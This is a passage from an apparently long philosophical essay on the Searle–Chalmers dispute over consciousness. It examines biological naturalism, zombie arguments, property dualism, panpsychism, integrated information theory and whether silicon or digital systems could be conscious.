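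In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) collects several reasons to doubt that silicon parts could replace neurons. One, from the philosopher Rosa Cao, concerns nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal and which diffuses freely through cell membranes. Silicon replacements would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places. Another is that neurons seem to fire some of their spikes to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which would make it hard to separate a neuron's signalling from its metabolism. Seth thinks we can't learn much about our world by imagining a silicon brain if we have good reason to believe that the laws of nature don't allow one.

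These examples make replacing neurons with chips look extremely difficult, but they don't show that it would be contrary to the laws of nature. Chalmers can also say that if nitric oxide affects what a person is disposed to do, it is part of the organization that the copy has to reproduce, and if it doesn't, the copy can leave it out. He would have to give up the idea that the level of neurons is detailed enough, but he had only called that probable.

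Seth's worries about digital computers are more serious. A program gives the same answer whether each step takes a nanosecond or an hour, and it runs in separate steps rather than changing continuously. If consciousness depends on precise timing or on continuous electromagnetic fields, a digital computer might only approximate what matters. But timing and fields can also be part of a causal pattern. Chalmers granted in 1996 that it wasn't obvious his automata could capture the organization on which minds depend, which might be continuous or even non-computable. So someone could agree with Chalmers about organization and still think that no digital computer will ever be conscious.

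### Metabolism and meat

Seth also proposes properties of the brain that might matter, which Chalmers complained that Searle hadn't done. Seth uses "biological naturalism" to mean that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. This differs from Searle's claim, since Searle's artificial brain of vacuum tubes wouldn't need to be alive to be conscious.

Seth starts from the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. The brain predicts the signals, compares the prediction with what arrives, and revises its guess to reduce the error. Some of these predictions are about the inside of the body and serve mainly to control it. A prediction about blood pressure, for example, can work as a target that the body then acts to meet. Seth suggests that emotions and moods depend on predictions of this kind.

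This regulation continues below the level of organs. Each neuron works to keep itself alive and regenerate its own material, which computers don't do. Engineers deliberately separate software from hardware, but Seth sees no such boundary in a brain. He connects the levels with the free energy principle, a mathematical theory according to which living things persist by staying in the states they predict. If minimising prediction error in the brain is continuous with the metabolism that keeps its cells alive, consciousness may depend on metabolism too. Seth acknowledges that the theory's larger claims are much debated.

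This gives biologists much more to work with than "causal powers" did. For example, it might explain why emotions feel good or bad while visual experience presents objects in space. It is less clear why a system that regulated itself in the same way but had no metabolism would feel nothing. A robot that had to keep its battery charged and its motors cool would face a similar control problem.

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner makes a related objection. Engineers already use predictive processing and the free energy principle to design AI systems, and some brain-like chips work in continuous time. Kleiner thinks most of the properties Seth discusses may be unique to living things only for now. Biological naturalists would then have to either count some near-future machines as alive or keep switching to whatever properties machines still lacked.

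Seth could accept the first option, since he says that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. Kleiner instead proposes defining biological naturalism as the claim that no formal description captures what makes organisms conscious. This definition avoids the dilemma, and it would exclude artificial systems to the extent that building them requires such a description. But it specifies only what consciousness is not, so Chalmers's original complaint applies again.

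Block looks for the crucial property in the brain's chemistry. His article "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" distinguishes computational roles from the "subcomputational" mechanisms that fill them, as one might distinguish a carburetor's job from the brass that does it. According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post about the article, Block considers the chemical half of the brain's electrochemical signalling. Chemical synapses let one neuron inhibit another, but he admits that some electrical synapses do this too. Learning is another possibility, since in brains it requires chemical synapses. He concludes that if biology is crucial, it will take a breakthrough to understand why.

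The blog post objects that Block hasn't identified a mechanism. If the chemistry affects what people do and say only by changing which neurons fire, anything else that changed the firing in the same way should work just as well. If the chemistry has some other effect, Block needs to say what it is. He could reply that he is asking what experience is rather than what it does, but then it is hard to see how anyone could test an answer.

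Schwitzgebel's own objection to this kind of view is that it takes consciousness out of psychology. If two systems learn, talk, cooperate and plan equally well but only one is conscious, consciousness seems to make no difference to anything a psychologist would study. This is awkward for Searle, who insisted that consciousness explains behaviour and wrote that "you can't write a book if you are unconscious". But he can reasonably reply that legs explain how people get around, even though cars get around without them. Consciousness could likewise be how human beings write books, even if a machine could write one in some other way.

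None of this requires a particular view of whether consciousness is physical. Block told the physicist Sean Carroll in a January 2026 interview that he agreed with Chalmers that there was a hard problem but was a physicalist. Christian de Weerd, in a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, points out that a dualist can also hold that consciousness requires biology, by saying that the laws of nature tie nonphysical experiences to biological states. Chalmers said in 1997 that property dualism was neutral about which physical systems support consciousness. So Searle could be right about the brain's biology without refuting Chalmers's dualism.

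## Whether Chalmers's theory leads to absurd conclusions

In a separate argument against Chalmers's dualism, Searle used *reductio ad absurdum*. He claimed that Chalmers's premises led to conclusions so absurd that something must be wrong with the premises. The argument works only if the premises lead to those conclusions and the conclusions are absurd. Chalmers disputed both claims and added that Searle was himself committed to property dualism.

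### Zombies and flying pigs

Searle thought that Chalmers's case for property dualism rested mainly on zombies. The argument goes like this:

1. We can conceive of a world with exactly the same particles, fields and forces as ours, obeying the same physical laws, in which nobody is conscious.
2. There is no contradiction in this, so such a world is logically possible.
3. If consciousness were a physical feature of our world, any world with the same physical facts would have to contain it.
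4. Therefore consciousness is a nonphysical feature of our world.

Searle accepted a more modest version of the zombie argument. He had imagined silicon chips that made a body say "I find this line of poetry thrilling" with no more feeling than a tape recorder. Since this involves no contradiction, he thought, consciousness can't simply be behaviour or functional organization. But he thought Chalmers was wrong to extend the argument to a being that matched a person down to the last molecule. If we may change the laws of nature, he wrote, we can also imagine a world with our microstructure in which pigs fly and rocks are alive, but it doesn't follow that flying and life are nonphysical.

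Chalmers found two mistakes in this argument. First, to show that flying is nonphysical, Searle would need a world physically identical to ours but without flying, and he instead imagined one with flying pigs added. Second, a world with flying pigs would not be physically identical to ours, because it would have extra matter above the ground. A world with living rocks would also differ physically from ours, because the molecules in those rocks would have to behave differently from the molecules in ordinary rocks.

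Searle granted the point about extra matter but replied that if consciousness is a physical feature of brains, then taking it away also changes the physical facts. He argued that Chalmers can therefore describe his zombie world as physically identical to ours only by assuming that consciousness isn't physical, which is what Chalmers set out to prove.

Chalmers answered online that he held only microphysics fixed and stipulated nothing about consciousness, rocks or pigs. He argued that one could in principle work out from the microphysical facts and laws where every pig is and how its digestion works, but not whether it feels anything. Searle had said that the facts of nature, "including the laws", do imply that a given brain is conscious. Chalmers agreed, provided that the laws include ones connecting brain processes with consciousness. But he said that no such laws are needed to work out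 where the pigs are, and that adding them to the basic description of the world is what he means by property dualism.

Chalmers wins this exchange, but many materialists would reject an earlier step in his argument, the inference from what is conceivable to what is possible. Someone who knows no chemistry can conceive that water is not H₂O, but if water is H₂O, it is H₂O in every possible world. Perhaps consciousness is a brain process in the same way, and zombies are impossible even though reasoning alone would not reveal this.

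The usual answer comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who argued that when we think we are imagining water that isn't H₂O, we are really imagining another liquid that looks and behaves like water. We can't explain away zombies like this, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Philosophers still disagree about whether this answer succeeds, but Searle didn't use the materialist reply in either of his 1997 pieces. He agreed with Chalmers that we can imagine our world's physical features without consciousness, and objected only that this required different laws of nature. Tárik de Athayde Prata, in *Sobre a relação entre as propriedades subjetivas e objetivas segundo o naturalismo*, thinks Searle falls back into property dualism here. If only a law of nature ties experiences to brains, an experience is something more than the brain process it is tied to.

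### Searle's denial

In *Why I am not a property dualist* (2008; first published in 2002; Portuguese version, *Por que eu não sou um dualista de propriedades*, 2014), Searle admits that to many people his view looks a lot like property dualism. His argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of reduction. He says consciousness is *causally reducible* to brain processes, because neurons cause all its features and it has no causal powers beyond theirs. But it isn't *ontologically reducible*, because it exists only as someone experiences it, whereas neurons exist whether or not anyone experiences them. Property dualists conclude that consciousness is something over and above the brain, while Searle says it is a state of the brain, as liquidity is a state of water.

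Searle also objects to counting kinds of things at all. He asks whether points scored in a football game or election results in Florida are mental or physical. He says we live in one world and can divide it up in as many ways as we like.

Searle's most interesting objection is to the phrase "gives rise to", which Chalmers often uses. Nobody says a brain gives rise to its weight or shape. Searle thinks the phrase implies that consciousness is a separate thing, like steam rising from a pot or frosting on a cake, rather than a property. If so, property dualism turns into the older view that the mind is a distinct substance. But rubbing a needle with a magnet gives rise to magnetism, which is still a property of the needle. If "gives rise to" implies a separate thing, so does Searle's own word, "cause".

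Sepetyi (2019), in *John Searle’s Naturalism as a Hybrid (Property-Substance) Version of Naturalistic Psychophysical Dualism*, mainly targets Searle's use of the word "cause". When one thing causes another, they are normally two things. Liquidity consists in molecules sliding past one another, so it isn't a further effect of the sliding. If neurons constituted consciousness in that way, Searle would be a materialist. If they cause something irreducible to themselves, he holds what property dualists hold. Refusing to call it "over and above" the brain changes only the words, and Sepetyi compares this to expecting dogs to stop barking once we call them cats.

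Other critics reach similar conclusions. Feser (2009) says that Searle's arguments against materialism entail property dualism. *Searle on consciousness and dualism* (1997) accuses Searle of trivializing the word "reduction", because he called the irreducibility of consciousness a trivial result of how we define things.

Hodges (2013) defends Searle in *Making Sense of Biological Naturalism*. She thinks property dualists use "irreducible" to mean that there are two fundamental kinds of property, while Searle means only that an objective description of the brain leaves out what experience is like for the subject. On her reading, he is an unusual identity theorist who holds that each experience is a brain event, but that neither the mental nor the physical description of it is more basic.

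This makes Searle's view consistent, but it doesn't fit what he told Chalmers. If a pain is a certain brain event, no world can contain that event without the pain, so a zombie world is impossible. Searle would have to take back his concession and use the materialist reply about water. *How can Searle avoid property dualism?* suggests one way to support that reply. We can never experience our own brain as a brain, so experience and brain may seem to be two things when they are one. Searle needs some argument like this to answer Chalmers's charge.

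### Two meanings of "pain"

Searle's first two charges are easier to answer when separated from his wording. He said that Chalmers gave "pain" two independent meanings, so that every conscious pain came with a nonconscious functional state also called pain. Searle said that he, as a native speaker of English, knew of no such nonconscious meaning. The dictionary defines pain as an unpleasant sensation.

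Chalmers holds that many mental words have a strong sense, which requires consciousness, and a weak sense, which applies with or without it. His example is subliminal perception, in which someone registers a word or picture without being aware of it. This counts as perception only in the weak sense. Conscious perception counts in both senses, so someone who consciously sees a tomato does not also have a second, nonconscious perception of it.

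Pain is a harder case for Chalmers than perception, since "subliminal pain" sounds like a contradiction. But this matters very little, because if English has no weak sense of "pain", he can invent a word for the state that leads from injury to yelling, and a zombie will have that state. Searle accepts unconscious beliefs and desires, although he says they count as mental only because they could become conscious. He and Chalmers disagree about which states should have psychological names, and neither position is absurd.

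### Whether consciousness explains anything

The charge that Chalmers makes consciousness irrelevant to behaviour is more serious. Chalmers accepts that the physical world is causally closed, meaning that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. We can therefore explain why a hand pulls back from a fire in terms of nerves and muscles, and Chalmers holds that pain is neither part of this explanation nor implied by it. Searle concluded that, on this view, anyone who thinks they ate because they were consciously hungry, or married because they were consciously in love, must be mistaken.

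Chalmers denied that this followed. He said "superfluous" would have been a better word than "irrelevant", because an explanation can be correct without being the only one. People do drink because they are thirsty, but we can explain their drinking without mentioning how thirst feels. He also took no position on whether consciousness causes anything. Physics describes how matter behaves but leaves open what matter is in itself, so consciousness might be part of the inner nature of the states that act as causes.

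These clarifications make the view less strange, but they don't help much with Searle's third charge, which concerns what people say about their own consciousness. Chalmers's zombie twin also writes a book called *The Conscious Mind*, in which he too insists that consciousness is real and irreducible, and his keystrokes have the same physical explanation as Chalmers's. So consciousness isn't needed to explain why Chalmers wrote a book saying that it exists. It is also hard to see how Chalmers can know that he is conscious if he would have made all the same judgments without being conscious. He had anticipated this problem in his 1995 manuscript of the book, whose contents page lists a chapter called "The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgment", with replies to arguments from self-knowledge, memory and reference. In 1997 he called the result counterintuitive but not fatal, and complained that Searle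 had ignored his defence of it.

Searle answered that he experiences the pain, the report, and his making the report because of the pain. He thought that a philosopher whose premises conflict with such plain facts should re-examine the premises. This is a reasonable way to treat a surprising conclusion, but it leaves open which premise to reject, and Searle accepts most of them. In his 2002 essay he agrees that the physical world is causally closed and that consciousness has no causal powers beyond those of neurons. He compares consciousness to the solidity of a piston, which has no powers beyond those of the piston's molecules but still matters, since a piston made of butter would not work.

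The comparison fails for the same reason as the flying pigs example. A complete account of the molecules in a piston implies that the piston is solid, so an explanation in terms of molecules already includes the solidity. Pain is different, because a complete account of a zombie's neurons doesn't imply that the zombie feels any. Because Searle grants that zombies are logically possible, he faces the same problem as Chalmers. Hodges's version of Searle's view would avoid the problem, since on that version the pain causes whatever the brain event causes.

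### Thermostats

Searle used his strongest language against panpsychism. In his May reply, he explained that he thought Chalmers arrived at it from the claim that functional organization gives rise to consciousness by carrying information. "Information" here means any physical difference that makes a difference, so even rain hitting the ground carries it. On this reasoning, everything carries information, so everything is conscious.

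Searle's best evidence was a section of Chalmers's book called "What is it like to be a thermostat?" Chalmers suggests that we could think of a thermostat's three experiences as something like all-black, all-white and all-gray fields of vision, although he adds that even this credits a thermostat with too much. He then says that if thermostats have experiences, there is probably experience everywhere, including in rocks and electrons.

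Searle's reconstruction is valid, but it needs the premise that all information has an experiential aspect, which Chalmers hadn't asserted. Searle quoted a sentence from page 286 saying that information has a physical and a phenomenal aspect. Two sentences later, Chalmers restricts this double-aspect principle to "at least some" physically realized information spaces (sets of possible states and the differences between them) and leaves open which ones. On page 293 he says he is considering both a constrained and an unconstrained version, and only the unconstrained version implies panpsychism. On page 299 he calls the question of panpsychism open, and on page 310 he says the double-aspect principle itself is more likely wrong than right. The passage about rocks and electrons that Searle printed in March also contains the condition "if the unrestricted double-aspect principle is correct".

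Searle also misidentified the view that Chalmers had called "strangely beautiful", thinking it was the view that the universe consists of little bits of consciousness. When Chalmers said that he rejected the view, Searle replied that Chalmers had not rejected it in his book. Chalmers explained that the phrase, on page 303, described a universe of pure information with no inner nature. He rejected that view because he thought a universe needs some inner nature, but he remained agnostic about whether the universe consists of bits of consciousness.

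Still, it is easy to mistake Chalmers's discussion of conscious thermostats for advocacy, as Searle did. Chalmers spent pages making the idea seem less ridiculous and wrote that thermostats "are really no different from brains here". He asked anyone who found the idea crazy to say what thermostats lacked, and said he could see no obviously necessary ingredient himself. But the chapter's title includes the words "some speculation", and a reviewer who accuses an author of being "explicitly committed" to a view should check the sentences around his quotations.

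The misreading also weakens the *reductio*. In May, Searle said he had never claimed that property dualism and functionalism logically implied his four consequences, only that these views emerged when Chalmers worked out the details. That describes the book fairly. But it also means one can reject panpsychism by dropping the unconstrained principle about information, while keeping both property dualism and nonreductive functionalism.

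Whether panpsychism is absurd is a separate question. Chalmers replied that Searle's point about nervous systems is a reason not to claim to know that thermostats are conscious, but doesn't show that they aren't. Searle had also argued in March that nothing in thermostats as a class could produce consciousness, because "thermostat" doesn't name a kind of physical object. A metal strip, a column of mercury or a person watching a thermometer can all do the job. This argument assumes that whether something is conscious depends on what it is made of, which a functionalist denies. Searle was entitled to find conscious thermostats very unlikely, but he hadn't shown that Chalmers was wrong to leave the question open.

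### From agnosticism to sympathy

Chalmers later moved closer to the view that Searle had accused him of holding. According to Sepetyi, Chalmers described his sympathies in 2013 as divided between a naturalistic form of substance dualism and Russellian monism, the idea that consciousness, or something that can add up to it, is the inner nature of what physics describes. This idea is called panpsychism if the basic ingredients are themselves conscious, and *panprotopsychism* if they give rise to consciousness only when combined in the right way.

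His reason came from the zombie argument and had little to do with thermostats carrying information. In its later form, the argument concludes that either materialism is false or some version of Russellian monism is true. A world might match ours in everything physics describes and yet contain no consciousness, because its particles have a different inner nature. Consciousness would then be part of what causes things to happen in our world, which is the possibility Chalmers had mentioned to Searle in 1997.

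Searle repeated the charge of panpsychism in his 2013 review of a book by the neuroscientist Christof Koch. Koch supported integrated information theory, which his colleague Giulio Tononi had developed. On this theory, consciousness is *integrated information*, roughly the information that a system has as a whole beyond what its parts have separately. In a letter that the New York Review of Books (2013) printed with Searle's reply, Koch and Tononi objected that this kind of information exists for the system itself and not for an observer. They also said that only local maxima of integrated information are conscious, so each American is conscious but the United States isn't, and consciousness isn't spread over everything like jam, to use Searle's comparison.

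This time the texts supported Searle. Tononi had written that a simple light sensor "enjoys exactly 1 bit of consciousness". Koch had called the theory "an elaborate version of panpsychism" and written that "the entire cosmos is suffused with sentience". The rule about local maxima determines where one consciousness ends and another begins, but the light sensor is still conscious under the theory.

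Searle repeated that information is observer-relative, but his last objection didn't depend on this. Even if we could measure a system's integrated information by physics alone, he could still ask why a system with a lot of it should feel anything. This is a good question, and it applies equally to synapses and peptides. Searle would say that we already know brains cause consciousness, whereas nobody knows this about light sensors. That is a reason to start with brains, but it doesn't explain why brains feel anything either.

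### Do dualism and functionalism conflict?

Searle called Chalmers's combination of functionalism and dualism "peculiar" because philosophers had developed functionalism to avoid dualism. He also complained that Chalmers used standard arguments against functionalism but refused to accept their conclusion. For example, Chalmers granted that a population of China with the right organization might lack consciousness, but then said that it would be conscious.

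In both complaints, Searle overlooks the difference between logical and natural possibility. The China example shows at most that organization and consciousness are not the same thing. They could still always occur together in the actual world, and Chalmers argues separately that they do. The history of functionalism explains why few people had combined the two views, but it gives no reason against combining them. Chalmers even suggested that a dualism tying consciousness specifically to biology might involve more tension.

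The panpsychism that Chalmers later found attractive faces a more difficult problem. In *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, Sebastián argues that the case for panpsychism, in which he includes panprotopsychism, undermines the case for organizational invariance. Panpsychism in this sense makes experience depend on the inner nature of the basic ingredients of matter. But according to organizational invariance, we can swap neurons for chips, vacuum tubes or people without changing the experience. If all of these produce exactly the same headache, the inner nature of the ingredients seems to make no difference to what the headache is like.

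A panpsychist could reply that the ingredients only make experience possible, and that organization determines what kind of experience it is. Sebastián answers that this allows a new version of the zombie argument. We can conceive of a world with the same physics and the same ingredients in which ripe tomatoes look blue, and panpsychism no longer explains why that world is impossible.

Sebastián also imagines a world with two kinds of basic ingredient that behave identically, only one of which can support consciousness. Marta, who lives there, has a terrible headache. Surgeons give her a switch that replaces the circuit responsible for the pain with a duplicate made of the other ingredient. When they flip it, the pain stops, but Marta notices no change and keeps complaining. Chalmers had called this kind of case implausible when the duplicate was made of silicon. But a panpsychist has to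 accept that such a world is possible, and no physical test could show that we don't live in it. Sebastián concludes that panpsychists have no good reason to believe in organizational invariance.

This second argument sets too high a standard of proof. Experiments can't rule out two indistinguishable kinds of matter, but we can prefer the simpler hypothesis that there is only one, as scientists do in other cases. If that is right, chips and neurons have the same basic ingredients, and Marta's switch is impossible in our world.

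The first argument is harder to answer. It doesn't affect the position Chalmers defended against Searle in 1997, that a law of nature connects organization directly with experience, whatever the system is made of. But that position gives consciousness no obvious causal role. Panpsychism gives it one by making consciousness part of what matter is, and then it is less clear why a silicon copy of Chalmers should see exactly the same red as he does.
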